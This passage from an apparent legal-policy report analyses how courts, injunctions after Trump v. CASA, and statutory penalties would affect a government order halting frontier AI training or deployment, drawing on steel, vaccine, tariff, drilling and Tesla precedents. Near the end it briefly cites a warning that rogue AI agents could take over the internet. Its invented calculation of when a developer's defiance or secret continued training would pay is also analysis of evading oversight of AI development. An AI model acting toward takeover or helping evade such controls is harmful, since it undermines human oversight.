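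The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule on Saturday, November 6. After the circuit lottery, the case moved to the Sixth Circuit, where a panel voted 2–1 on December 17 to lift the suspension, putting the rule back in force after 41 days. The first deadline had already passed, so the agency promised not to penalise anyone before January 10, or before February 9 for breaking the testing requirement.

Business groups and states applied to the Supreme Court within hours. The Justices heard argument on the applications on January 7, an unusual step, and suspended the rule again on January 13 by a 6–3 vote. The agency had predicted that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent hundreds of thousands of hospital stays in six months. The majority said that weighing lives against costs was not the Court's job, and that Congress had probably not given a workplace agency power over a risk that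 people also face at home and at school.

On the same day, the Court let a different vaccine requirement go ahead, for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health-insurance money. Five Justices thought the statute behind it was broad enough to authorize it. The pandemic was equally dangerous in both cases, and the outcomes differed because the two laws were worded differently.

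### The emergency tariffs, 2025–26

President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in February 2025. Importers sued, and on May 28 three judges of the Court of International Trade ruled that the Act did not authorise the tariffs and gave officials ten days to stop collecting them.

Officials never had to stop collecting the tariffs during the appeals. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, issued an administrative stay on May 29 and replaced it with a stay pending appeal on June 10. On August 29 its judges agreed, 7–4, that the tariffs were unlawful, but they delayed the effect of their ruling until mid-October so the government could appeal to the Supreme Court. The Justices took the case on September 9, heard it on November 5 and ruled 6–3 against the President on February 20, 2026.

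The government lost at every level but still collected the tariffs for 268 days after the first court ruled them unlawful. On the day of the final ruling, the President announced a new tariff under another statute.

### The weeks in between

In all three cases the President's side lost at the end, and the end often came too late to matter much.

| Measure | First court to block it | Higher court restores it | Supreme Court rules against it | Days in force between the first block and the Supreme Court's ruling |
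|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 29, 1952 | April 30, 1952 | June 2, 1952 | 33 of 34 |
| Vaccine-or-test rule | November 6, 2021 | December 17, 2021 | January 13, 2022 | 27 of 68 |
| Emergency tariffs | May 28, 2025 | May 29, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | 267 of 268 |

The legal status of each measure changed at least three times, but the stays made almost all the practical difference. A single vote on April 30, 1952, kept the mills under government control for another month, and two short orders from the Federal Circuit kept the tariffs in effect for nearly nine months. The vaccine rule's 41-day suspension delayed its first deadlines by weeks, and the agency had been able to enforce any part of the rule for only three days when the Supreme Court intervened.

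Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *CASA* that several years can pass before a final ruling on a major federal policy, and that the Court's decision on interim relief will often effectively settle the policy's status until then.

A halt order could go through the same sequence quickly. If a trial judge blocks the order between day 12 and day 28, as the pace of the wind cases suggested, the appeals judges might issue an administrative stay the next day and decide on the longer stay 7 to 13 days after the trial judge's ruling, as in the Illinois and tariff cases. If the loser applies to the Supreme Court immediately and waits 18 days for a decision, the interim question is settled between day 37 and day 59. If the appeals judges grant the longer stay, the developer will have been free to run its models for about one day, despite winning in the trial court. If they refuse it, the developer gets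 two or three weeks more, or longer if the Justices are slow.

A company could do little training in one day, and if it had moved its chips to other work, it might not restart until it knew whether the injunction would last.

### Would judges treat a halt like these measures?

These cases are famous partly because the President lost them, so they are weak evidence of how often emergency orders survive. They are better evidence about timing, though even there the judges were protecting different things. The stays in the steel and tariff cases kept steel production and tariff payments going, while the Fifth Circuit's stay let employers carry on as before. Judges often describe a stay as a way to preserve the status quo, but a halt order makes the status quo unclear. The government would point out that the servers have been off for three weeks, while the developer would say that the status quo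 is the last undisputed position, when the servers were on.

The tariff case is probably the least reliable guide. Importers could seek refunds, which made it easier for judges to let the government keep collecting the tariffs, but a developer can't recover lost time. That is a reason to give a developer a quicker and more sympathetic hearing than the importers had, though unrecoverable losses were not enough to win Anthropic a stay.

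The steel case is closer, because the government warned the courts that stopping production would endanger soldiers, and the judges had to act before they could test that claim. A majority of the appeals court chose to keep the seizure going for a few more days. Judges who hear that a model can attack power grids would have an even stronger reason to suspend an injunction before reading the papers. If the claim is true, refusing an administrative stay could harm the public more than a few days' delay would harm the developer.

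The vaccine rule is the main evidence that judges might not defer. The government had a real emergency and an estimate of the lives at stake, but it lost because the statute didn't authorize the rule. Most of the statutes available for a halt are also a poor basis for one. In the Illinois case, six Justices refused to let the President deploy troops while the case continued because they doubted that the statute allowed it. A developer with a strong argument that the government lacked legal power would have some hope at the Supreme Court even if the Justices believed the model was dangerous.

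How easily a mistake could be undone may matter most, and the deportation case illustrates this better than the three famous ones. The Justices acted overnight because a removal might have been permanent. If an injunction allowed a developer to give the public access to a model or publish its weights, the developer could do so in an afternoon and make a later stay useless. Government lawyers would ask the trial judge for a delay like the one Lin allowed, and would have a motion ready for the court of appeals in case the judge refused. Appeals judges would have less reason to hurry over an injunction that only let training resume, so a developer that mainly wants to resume training might do better to ask only for that.

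## Whom a court's block protects after Trump v. CASA

Until 2025, a trial judge could often stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who had not sued. This is called a universal or nationwide injunction. The Supreme Court mostly ended the practice in June 2025 in Trump v. CASA. A developer that has not joined a lawsuit against a halt order may therefore still have to obey the order, even if a competitor wins an injunction that survives every appeal.

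### What the Court held

The case began with President Trump's order of January 20, 2025, which denied citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each blocked the order for everyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions to the people, groups and states that had sued.

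In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, decided on June 27, 2025, six Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court largely agreed that universal injunctions "likely exceed" the power Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. Justice Barrett's opinion read the Act as allowing only the kinds of orders that courts traditionally gave at the country's founding, which protected the parties to the case. The Court suspended the injunctions only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give "complete relief" to each plaintiff with a right to sue.

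Barrett illustrated complete relief with the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. A judge who orders the music off helps the whole street, because it can't be turned off for only one house. But only the person who sued can go back to court to enforce the order if the music starts again. A judge may grant less than complete relief, but not more.

A judge can let one developer restart its servers without lifting the halt for others, unlike in the loud music example, where an order protecting one neighbor also helps the rest. If the developer rents its chips and the halt order also binds the cloud company that owns them, the injunction would have to protect the cloud company too, but the judge could limit that protection to the chips the developer rents.

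A firm that wasn't a party to the case can't automatically rely on another firm's win. In private disputes, a defendant that has lost an argument once sometimes can't make it again against a new opponent. Barrett noted that this rule doesn't apply to the federal government, which can argue the same point again against each developer. One trial judge's opinion also doesn't bind other judges in the same district, though they would certainly read it.

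The Justices did not decide whether a judge can vacate an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, that is, set it aside so that it binds nobody. They also left open whether an association can win protection for members it hasn't named, and whether a state can sue on behalf of its residents. They accepted that people can still bring class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, if they meet the usual requirements.

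### The year after the ruling

CASA did little to help the government enforce the citizenship order itself. The Court had delayed the order's start until July 27, 30 days after the ruling. On July 10 a judge in New Hampshire issued an injunction protecting a nationwide class of hundreds of thousands of affected children, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The Ninth Circuit then upheld the universal injunction from Washington State. It accepted that families move between states, so a narrower block would still have harmed the states that sued.

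The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) identified 34 cases in which judges had issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the CASA ruling. A year after the ruling, 14 of those injunctions were still in effect, two had become injunctions for nationwide classes, and two protected only the plaintiffs. Courts had cancelled five, and only one of those decisions rested even partly on CASA.

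Judges also issued 16 new nationwide injunctions in the year after the ruling, at about a fifth of the earlier monthly rate. CASA probably explains some of that drop, but the President also signed fewer executive orders, with 104 in that year compared with 164 in the five months before. Some plaintiffs instead asked for class-wide or Administrative Procedure Act relief, which the count mostly leaves out. Sixteen in a year is still a lot compared with the 28 that the same researchers found in all four years of the Biden administration.

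Businesses can still win this kind of order. States were plaintiffs in only three of the 16 new cases, and a bank, a hospital association and a filter maker were the lead plaintiffs in three others.

### Will vacatur be next?

Scholars disagree about how far CASA's logic extends. Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, reads the ruling as closing one path to broad relief and leaving the others in place. She filed a brief against the government's position in CASA, so her reading is not neutral, but it follows the opinion's text closely. For example, Barrett wrote of relief that is the only "feasible option", and Sohoni infers that a judge may still block a policy for everyone when a narrower order would be unworkable.

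Sohoni makes a more surprising argument about vacatur, in which a court throws out a whole regulation. The CASA majority pointed to court decisions from the 1820s and 1870s to preserve a 1908 precedent that lets people sue officials to stop unconstitutional enforcement. Sohoni reasons that if decisions made decades later help explain the Judiciary Act of 1789, then decisions made after 1946 should help explain the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed that year. Courts were throwing out whole regulations by the 1950s and 1960s.

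Others expect the Justices to restrict vacatur next. The Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the Justice Department has argued since 2018 that this only means ignoring the action in the case at hand. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) concluded that CASA gives this argument some support. The law firm Blank Rome agreed in *Universal Vacatur in Transition*, and expects the Court to take up the question soon. So does Nicholas Bagley, a law professor critical of vacatur, who told Bloomberg Government in *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* that the question "seems to cry out for Supreme Court review".

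The Supreme Court may not have the votes to abolish vacatur. Justice Gorsuch doubts that Congress meant to give judges this power, but Justice Kavanaugh called the government's position "both novel and wrong" in 2024. In the research-grant case of August 2025, at least five Justices appeared to assume that a trial judge could vacate an agency's guidance, by Sohoni's count. One was Justice Barrett, who had written CASA two months earlier. Lower courts have kept using the power. In December 2025 a judge in Maine relied on it to block a federal drug-rebate programme, including for hospitals that weren't part of the case.

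No ruling had settled the matter by July 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court came closest in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), decided on June 30, when it reviewed the New Hampshire injunction and held that the citizenship order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The New Hampshire judge had certified the class only "provisionally". The government had called that a short cut, as the blog Notice & Comment recounts, and a brief from the law professor Michael Morley (2026) argued that nationwide class injunctions may be inconsistent with traditional limits on courts. The Justices affirmed the judge's decision, so the class-wide injunction survived, and lawyers will cite that. But it is weak support for the method, because the Court had taken the case to decide who is a citizen, not whether judges can block an order this way.

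The Court may have to decide the issue in a later case. In July the Department of Justice filed a petition in *Mullin v. National TPS Alliance* (2026), asking the Court to review an order that set aside decisions to end temporary protection for Venezuelans and cut it back for Haitians.

### One order or five letters

Vacatur would be the most useful remedy for a developer that hasn't sued. It cancels the order itself, while an injunction only restricts what officials may do to the plaintiff. The judge has to find that the agency acted unlawfully, but doesn't have to find irreparable harm. Judges can also suspend an agency's action for everyone while the case continues. The Fifth Circuit did so with the vaccine-or-test rule in 2021, and its stay protected every large employer, not just those that had sued.

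How many firms a vacatur protects depends on how officials wrote the halt. The Congressional Research Service explains that vacatur reaches exactly as far as the action under challenge. Vacating a student-loan regulation may affect millions of borrowers, while vacating a construction permit may affect one builder. If Commerce issues a single order that names five developers, vacating it frees all five. If Commerce sends five separate letters, vacating one leaves the other four in force. An is-informed letter is addressed to one company, so under the department's usual method, vacating a letter frees only that company.

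In the wind cases, each of the five projects received its own order, and each company had to win its own case. Revolution Wind got its injunction three weeks before Sunrise Wind, although the two projects had received nearly identical orders. The same judge decided both cases, but Sunrise sued later and agreed to a slower timetable, so the gap had little to do with CASA.

Two exclusions make vacatur less useful against a halt order than against most regulations.

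The more important exemption is the one the Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce, which generally prevents a developer that receives an is-informed letter from asking for vacatur or a stay under the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer can still seek an injunction, but CASA limits injunctions to the plaintiffs.

The Administrative Procedure Act also excludes the President. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency", so a court can't use the Act to set aside an order that the President issues personally. A developer would instead sue the officials who enforce the order and seek an injunction against them. If Commerce turns the President's order into its own directive, a judge could vacate that directive. If the President uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and names the firms and models in the order itself, a judge would have much less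 to vacate.

The Defense Production Act is better for challengers. It exempts regulations issued under it from the usual rule-making steps but not from court review, so a judge could vacate a Commerce order under that Act for every firm the order covers.

### Five firms are too few for a class

Class actions have become the best-known substitute for universal injunctions, but Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a class so numerous that naming every member in the lawsuit would be impracticable. There is no fixed minimum, but more than forty members is usually enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026). Five developers would very probably fail this test, because all five could easily be named in the complaint.

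Developers might fail other requirements for a class action too. The plaintiffs who bring one must protect the interests of the absent members, but a developer has an obvious reason not to mind a halt that still binds its rivals. The members must also share a legal question that has the same answer for all of them, which would be doubtful if the government had stopped one firm because its model helps hackers and another because its security was poor.

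The developers don't need a class, however, because they can sue together. After CASA, an injunction for five firms that sue together protects all five. Sohoni cites a California case in which a judge let many cities and counties from different states join one suit against the administration. A joint suit by developers would in principle be simpler to organise than that one, but they would have to agree on their arguments, and perhaps on whether to oppose the halt.

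Their customers could form a class, because thousands of companies build products on each leading model and, if the order has taken that model offline, they share the question of whether the order is lawful. Some judges have provisionally certified a class on the day the plaintiffs filed. A judge can also protect the proposed members before certifying anything, as the Supreme Court did in *A.A.R.P.*, the overnight deportation case. William Rubenstein, an expert on class actions, told Harvard Law School that the 7–2 decision on this point is "a fairly strong precedent".

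The order restricts the developer, not its customers, so to help a class of customers the judge would have to stop the government from punishing the developer for serving them. If the class included most of the developer's customers, this would come close to lifting the halt on public access, even if the developer had chosen not to sue. A single customer would get much less. If Legion LegalTech had won its case in June 2026, Commerce could have responded with a licence that covered only Legion.

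A halted developer's cloud customers could also lose protection if the Supreme Court narrowed vacatur, because the order would harm them without regulating them. In *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, Nachmany (2025) warns that people in that position may get no relief if "set aside" means only that a judge disregards an agency's action when the agency tries to enforce it, since the agency never enforces it against them.

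None of this would help much if the order halted a training run, because customers can't easily show that they have lost a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Trade associations and states

A trade association can often sue on its members' behalf. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged the Justices in CASA to confirm that such a suit can win relief for every affected member, but the Court did not resolve the question. This uncertainty matters for an association with thousands of members, some of whom may not want the government to identify them, but hardly matters for five developers, because the association could list them.

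So an association to which all five belong could ask the court to protect all of them on the first day. It could also sue on behalf of a firm that doesn't want to be seen suing an important customer. But an association needs the support of its members, who may disagree. A developer that wants the halt to continue would object, and so might one that thinks it can get a better deal in private.

State lawsuits are a weaker route to a broad block. California could argue that a halt costs it tax revenue, or that its agencies and universities rely on the models. A judge might find the tax loss too indirect, and could remedy the loss of access by letting state bodies use the models while the halt continues for everyone else. In the citizenship cases, the states needed broad relief because people move between states. It is hard to see a similar reason why California would need an idle training run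 to restart. Justice Alito also warned in CASA that judges should be strict about letting states sue to protect their residents' rights.

### Five developers, two of which sue

Suppose the Commerce Department sends separate but identical halt orders to five developers, A to E, and all five stop training the same night. A and B sue the next morning. The others don't sue, because C is negotiating with officials, D sells to the military and doesn't want to offend the government, and E suspects the government may be right. On day 20, within the range the wind cases suggested, a judge grants A and B a preliminary injunction.

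A and B may resume training that afternoon. C, D and E are still bound by their own orders and could face penalties if they restarted, even though a judge has just found that an order with the same wording is probably unlawful.

The judge has unintentionally given A and B an advantage over the other three companies. While those three are idle, A and B can finish a model, sign customers and hire frustrated engineers. They also have no reason to ask for a broader injunction. Before CASA, C could have let A pay for a lawsuit that protected them both. Now C has to file its own suit, and it would want to do so within days.

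C, D and E would have some advantages over A and B. They could copy filings that have already worked. Their claim of irreparable harm would be stronger, because they would be falling behind rivals they can name under an order that no longer applies to everyone. Waiting three weeks shouldn't hurt their case much, since a wind company that waited about as long still won.

How long they wait depends mostly on who hears the case. The federal court in San Francisco has a procedure for sending related cases to the same judge, who might extend the protection to C within a few days. A judge new to the dispute would want longer. The table assumes that C gets a temporary restraining order after three days, that D waits 12 days, as Vineyard Wind did, and that E files elsewhere and waits 27 days, as in the slowest of the wind cases. It also assumes that no higher court steps in.

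| Developer | Sues | May resume | Days behind A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Day 1 | Day 20 | 0 |
| C | Day 21 | Day 24 | 4 |
| D | Day 22 | Day 34 | 14 |
| E | Day 25 | Day 52 | 32 |

At $4.8 million a day for a cluster of 100,000 chips, D's extra two weeks would cost about $67 million, and E's extra month about $154 million. The lost position might cost more if a leading model keeps its lead for only a few months.

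Meanwhile, the government could withdraw all five orders, send C, D and E new orders with better evidence so that A's victory no longer fits their case, or appeal. If the court of appeals suspends the injunction on day 21, all five developers are stopped again, and the late filers have lost almost nothing by waiting.

The government might also decline to appeal, accept that A and B are free, and keep the other companies stopped for as long as possible. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a general worry about narrow injunctions, since a government that has lost only to a few plaintiffs can carry on against everyone else. The strategy would not work well against five companies with large legal budgets, because they would all be in court before the end of the month.

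The uneven period would also probably end once the Supreme Court decides whether the order applies during the rest of the litigation, which might happen between day 37 and day 59 on the timings estimated earlier. Kavanaugh wrote in CASA that the ruling concerns only "the interim before the interim", meaning the weeks before the Supreme Court makes that decision about a major policy. After *Boyle*, lower courts would be expected to treat like cases alike, so the five developers would probably get the same answer. In the example, E might get that answer from the Supreme Court before its own judge had ruled.

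If all five developers sue on the first morning, CASA might not delay them at all. It may even lead to earlier lawsuits, because a developer can no longer safely wait for someone else to win.

### A halt that binds thousands

CASA matters much more if the order applies to many people and organizations. The government might forbid anyone to run a model whose weights are already public, or require every cloud customer to get a licence before starting a large computing job. University laboratories, start-ups and hobbyists would have to obey. Most don't have a lawyer ready, and many would hear about a favourable ruling only if it applied to them.

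Before CASA, one plaintiff could have won a universal injunction blocking the order for everyone. Now, how quickly a court can protect everyone depends on whether another broad remedy is available. If Commerce acts under the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a judge could stay its rule for everyone as quickly as for one plaintiff, so CASA would add almost no delay, at least until the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

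Under export controls, the users would probably need to sue as a class. That could add no time if the judge protects the proposed class immediately, or perhaps two weeks if the judge wants to hear arguments first. The New Hampshire judge acted 13 days after CASA, but the class in that case was unusually easy to define. Cloud customers are more varied, and the government would argue that a foreign laboratory, a bank and a student present different risks and need different injunctions. Rule 23 doesn't allow this type of class when each member would need a different injunction. In the CASA litigation itself, a Maryland judge certified a class of only the children, leaving out the parents because their circumstances varied too much.

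If the users can't sue as a class, a few well-funded ones could be running the model again within weeks, while thousands of others remain bound by the order, possibly for months, until the government gives up or a higher court rules. If the order covered only five developers, the delay would be roughly a few days to a month and would affect only those that didn't sue at the start.

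## Whether firms would stop while they sue

The five-developer example assumed that all of them stop training on the night the letters arrive. But a letter from the Commerce Department doesn't physically stop training, and a developer that ignores it delays the operational stop for as long as it can resist. Most of the evidence suggests that firms would obey. However, much of it comes from cases where the penalties were large or the firm had little to gain by continuing, and a training run may not meet either condition.

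### Obey, obey and sue, or carry on

A developer can obey quietly and try to get the order lifted by talking to officials, which makes most sense if it expects a short halt. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it switched off its models within hours but also published its objections. It called the directive a misunderstanding on the evening it arrived and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible.

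A developer can also obey the order while it sues, as the offshore wind companies did. It loses money every day until a judge rules, but it breaks no law. It also keeps the judge's goodwill, which matters because injunctions are discretionary and judges can refuse one to a company that has behaved badly.

A developer could also keep training and, if the government fines or prosecutes it, argue that the order was never valid. People accused of breaking an agency's order can often raise that defence, but Congress can take it away. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had charged more than wartime price controls allowed. The sellers could not argue at their trial that the controls were invalid, because Congress had created a special court for such challenges and they had not used it. A developer that ignored an order under a direct-review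 statute might lose the defence in the same way.

Criminal penalties under the three main statutes apply only to "willful" violations, which roughly means that the offender knew the conduct was unlawful. A developer's sincere belief that the order was void would probably not be a defence. In a 1991 tax case, *Cheek v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that someone who honestly misunderstands the tax code may have a defence, but that believing the code unconstitutional is no defence for someone who understands it. An executive who has read the letter and discussed it with lawyers looks more like someone who understands the law but disputes its validity.

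### The penalties

| Statute | Maximum civil fine for each violation | Maximum criminal penalty for each wilful violation |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | $374,474, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million fine; 20 years in prison for individuals |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | $377,700, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million fine; 20 years in prison for individuals |
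| Defense Production Act | None | $10,000 fine, one year in prison, or both |

Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Penalties*, sets the export penalties, and Congress set nearly identical ones for the emergency powers statute. The Defense Production Act's penalty, in section 4513 of the same title, also called *Penalties*, is much smaller. The civil fines started at $300,000 for export violations and $250,000 under the emergency powers statute. The current figures date from 2025 and are in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

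Section 3571 of Title 18, a general federal law on criminal fines, raises the maximum fine for a company convicted under the Defense Production Act to $200,000. Under any of the three statutes, it also lets a judge fine an offender up to twice what it gained, if prosecutors can prove the amount.

Executives could be prosecuted personally, because the export statute applies to anyone who causes, permits or approves a violation. A chief executive who told engineers to keep a model online for foreign users could face up to 20 years in prison, and so could the engineers who complied.

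Penalties would not come quickly. Commerce can impose a civil fine only after offering the company a formal hearing, and a criminal trial takes even longer. A developer deciding whether to stop would be weighing a possible penalty some years away against the immediate cost of idle chips.

### An invented calculation

The business figures in this example are invented, but the legal maximums are real. Suppose an order halts a developer's main training run and a judge will rule on day 20. The idle cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, as before. Suppose the company also loses $15.2 million a day as its lead over rivals shrinks, because customers and staff leave and its next model will spend less time as the best on sale. Obeying then costs $20 million a day, or $400 million by the time the judge rules.

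The company saves that $400 million if it carries on. Against the saving, it has to set the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, which for simplicity is the chance that the courts uphold the order. So disobedience pays when:

*saving > penalty × chance that the order is upheld*

Dividing the saving by the penalty gives the break-even chance.

| Penalty if the order is upheld | Amount | Disobedience pays if the chance of that is |
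|---|---|---|
| One Defense Production Act fine, at the company maximum | $200,000 | Anything up to 100% |
| One emergency powers fine, at twice the value of 20 days' chip rental | $192 million | Anything up to 100% |
| A criminal fine of twice the company's gain | $800 million | Below 50% |
| Civil fines for 10,000 export violations | $3.74 billion | Below about 11% |

If the fine is twice the gain, a company that disobeys breaks even at a 50% chance of losing in court, however large the gain is. But prosecutors would find it hard to prove what a lead was worth. If they could prove only the $96 million in chip costs, the fine would be $192 million, and disobeying would pay even if the company was sure to lose.

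The size of the fine depends mostly on the number of violations. If Commerce bars foreigners from a public model and the developer leaves it online, every foreign user might count as a separate violation. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a developer of that size could pass 10,000 violations within an hour. A training run is one continuous activity, so a court might count it as one violation, or perhaps one for each day. At the basic rate under the emergency powers statute, daily violations over 20 days would come to about $7.6 million. Fines alone therefore give a developer a strong reason to take a banned model offline but little reason to stop a banned training run.

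### What the sum leaves out

The most important omission is prison. The person who approved the decision would serve the sentence, whereas the $400 million belongs to the company. Many executives would not accept even a 2% chance of several years in prison to keep training on schedule.

A company convicted of an export offence also forfeits any property of its own that it used to commit the offence. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each (another invented figure), losing them would cost $3 billion, which alone would lower the break-even chance to about 13%. The company would not forfeit rented chips, since the statute covers only the offender's own property. Commerce can also bar the company and its affiliates from exporting for up to ten years. SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Penalties and Sanctions* also lists suspension or debarment from government contracts, which would hurt developers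 that sell to the military.

Whether the developer stops also depends on its suppliers and funders. The export statute forbids anyone to finance or service an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur in connection with it. A cloud company that had seen the order would therefore have reason to switch off the machines it rents to the developer, and a bank or investor would have reason to withhold money. A developer with its own data centres and plenty of cash would be harder to stop this way.

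Customers' lawyers would add to the pressure on firms to stop. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig published a note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advising clients to find every tool that could call the two models, consider disabling or rerouting it, and record when they cut off access. If Anthropic had left the models running, many of its business customers would probably have stopped using them anyway.

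Some staff might refuse to work on an unlawful run. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. They did not promise to stop work, and someone who wants the option of a slowdown might still oppose a particular order. But a large run needs many engineers, each of whom would risk prosecution, and any one of them could report it to the government.

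The developer might expect to pay far less than the maximum fine, which would make disobeying the order more attractive. The Commerce Department can settle cases and reduce fines for companies that have cooperated. A company that the government depends on might expect to pay very little.

Most developers would probably lose more than they gained by openly defying an order under the export or emergency powers statutes. This is less clear under the Defense Production Act, where the maximum prison term is one year and the other sanctions are weaker. That is a problem for the government because export law, despite its stronger penalties, can't easily be applied to a training run.

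### Drillers who won and stayed idle

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months and ordered the operators of 33 wells to stop. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to nearly all of those operators, sued on June 7 with about 40 other companies. On June 22, a trial judge in New Orleans blocked the suspension.

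The operators were now free to drill, and Interior wrote to tell each of them that the suspension had no legal effect on their operations "at this time". But that same day the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would issue a new order within days. Six days later one of his officials repeated this at a meeting with the industry. An executive who was there took it as a signal that companies should not pay to restart, because the next order would stop them again, according to the appeals court's later opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013).

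Drilling largely did not resume in the 20 days between the companies' court victory and the government's replacement order. On July 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction but said the government could come back if drilling was about to start, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Vacate Preliminary Injunction as Moot* (2010). Four days later Salazar replaced the blocked order with one that had the same scope and a longer explanation. He lifted the new order on October 12, 137 days after the first order was issued.

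The trial judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed because the injunction had not forbidden a new order. One judge dissented, comparing the department's conduct to a "wink-and-a-nod", according to Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium*.

An operator that drilled during those 20 days would have risked no penalty, but it would have risked paying to restart a well and then having to abandon it partway. It also needed Interior's permission for future wells, so it presumably had a reason not to embarrass the department.

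An AI developer would probably resume training during the same gap, because restarting and stopping again costs it little and, on the invented figures, 20 days of training are worth $400 million. The drilling case is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would stay idle after winning in court. It does suggest that officials can prolong a halt just by announcing that another order is coming, particularly if the developer has already moved its chips to other work.

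### Tesla reopens early

In March 2020, Tesla kept its car factory in Fremont, California, open despite an emergency order to close. This is the best-known recent case of a large technology company openly defying such an order. Six Bay Area counties had ordered most businesses to close in the middle of that month because of Covid-19. Elon Musk told Tesla's employees that he planned to keep working, and the factory closed a week late, after a public dispute involving the county sheriff's office.

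Tesla asked a court on May 9 for an injunction that would let it operate immediately, according to The Hill's *Tesla drops lawsuit against California county after plant allowed to reopen*. It did not wait for an answer before restarting the factory on May 11, the date given in O'Brien's (2020) *Tesla Drops Suit Against Calif. County Over Lockdown Order*. Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be on the production line and asked that, "if anyone is arrested", it be only him, according to KQED's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Reopens Fremont Plant, Defying County Orders*.

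The police arrested nobody. County officials described the restart as preparation for reopening and said they were negotiating with the plant's managers. According to KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020), the two sides had already been close to agreeing on a May 18 reopening, and the factory returned to full production that week. Tesla dropped its lawsuit on May 20, having gained about a week without legal consequences.

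Tesla hadn't risked much by reopening. Breaking a county health order in California was a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 90 days in jail. The fine was tiny compared with the value of a week's production, and the county had strong reasons not to jail the head of a factory with 10,000 workers. Jim Wunderman, who led a regional business group, told KQED that booksellers and florists "don't have the leverage Tesla had". The former labour secretary Robert Reich called the reopening a terrible precedent for the same reason.

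A leading AI developer would have that sort of leverage too, but defying the order would mean facing the federal government and perhaps 20 years in prison. Musk's AI company, xAI, behaved differently in Minnesota, where it said it would suspend features rather than risk much larger fines. These are only two decisions by companies under one man, but they are consistent with firms being more likely to comply when the penalties are larger.

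Tesla's week-long delay in March 2020 may be the more useful part of the story. A list of firms that complied would include Tesla because it eventually closed, but if a developer took a week to comply with a halt order, that delay would be longer than any other step before the first court hearing.

### Leaders who say they want to slow down

Several heads of AI companies have said that development should slow down, which might make them more willing to obey a halt order. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of new models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet, perhaps within six months. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay that day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

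None of them promised to obey a halt order. They supported a slower pace for the whole industry, under rules they would help write, and Amodei said American companies could slow down only by as much as they lead China. Berkowitz also suggested that endorsing restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Such statements require little sacrifice. Altman gave up more when he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have several reasons to delay a share sale.

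The statements may matter more in court. If a company's chief executive has warned of a catastrophe within months, its lawyers will struggle to argue that there is no emergency. The D.C. Circuit has already used Amodei's public remarks against Anthropic in the supply-chain case. The leaders' statements make a judge more likely to uphold a halt, which makes it riskier for their companies to disobey one.

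A halt is also easier for a firm to accept if it binds every rival. If all the leading developers stop together, none falls behind the others, and in the invented example the cost of obeying drops from $20 million a day to $4.8 million, the cost of the idle chips. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The temptation to cheat does not shrink in the same way, because a developer that secretly keeps training when everyone else has stopped gains on all of them. Continuing could still be worth about $20 million a day. Each company would therefore be more willing to obey if it could see that the others had stopped, but it can't see their training runs. The resulting model would be hard to hide, though, because it has little commercial use until the company releases it, and officials would then ask when it was trained.

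A halt aimed at one firm is more likely to provoke a fight than one that applies to every firm, because the target falls further behind its competitors each day and may well feel singled out. Anthropic was the only firm targeted, and it objected in its June statement that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still obeyed. A firm is more likely to turn off its servers and sue within days than to defy the order.

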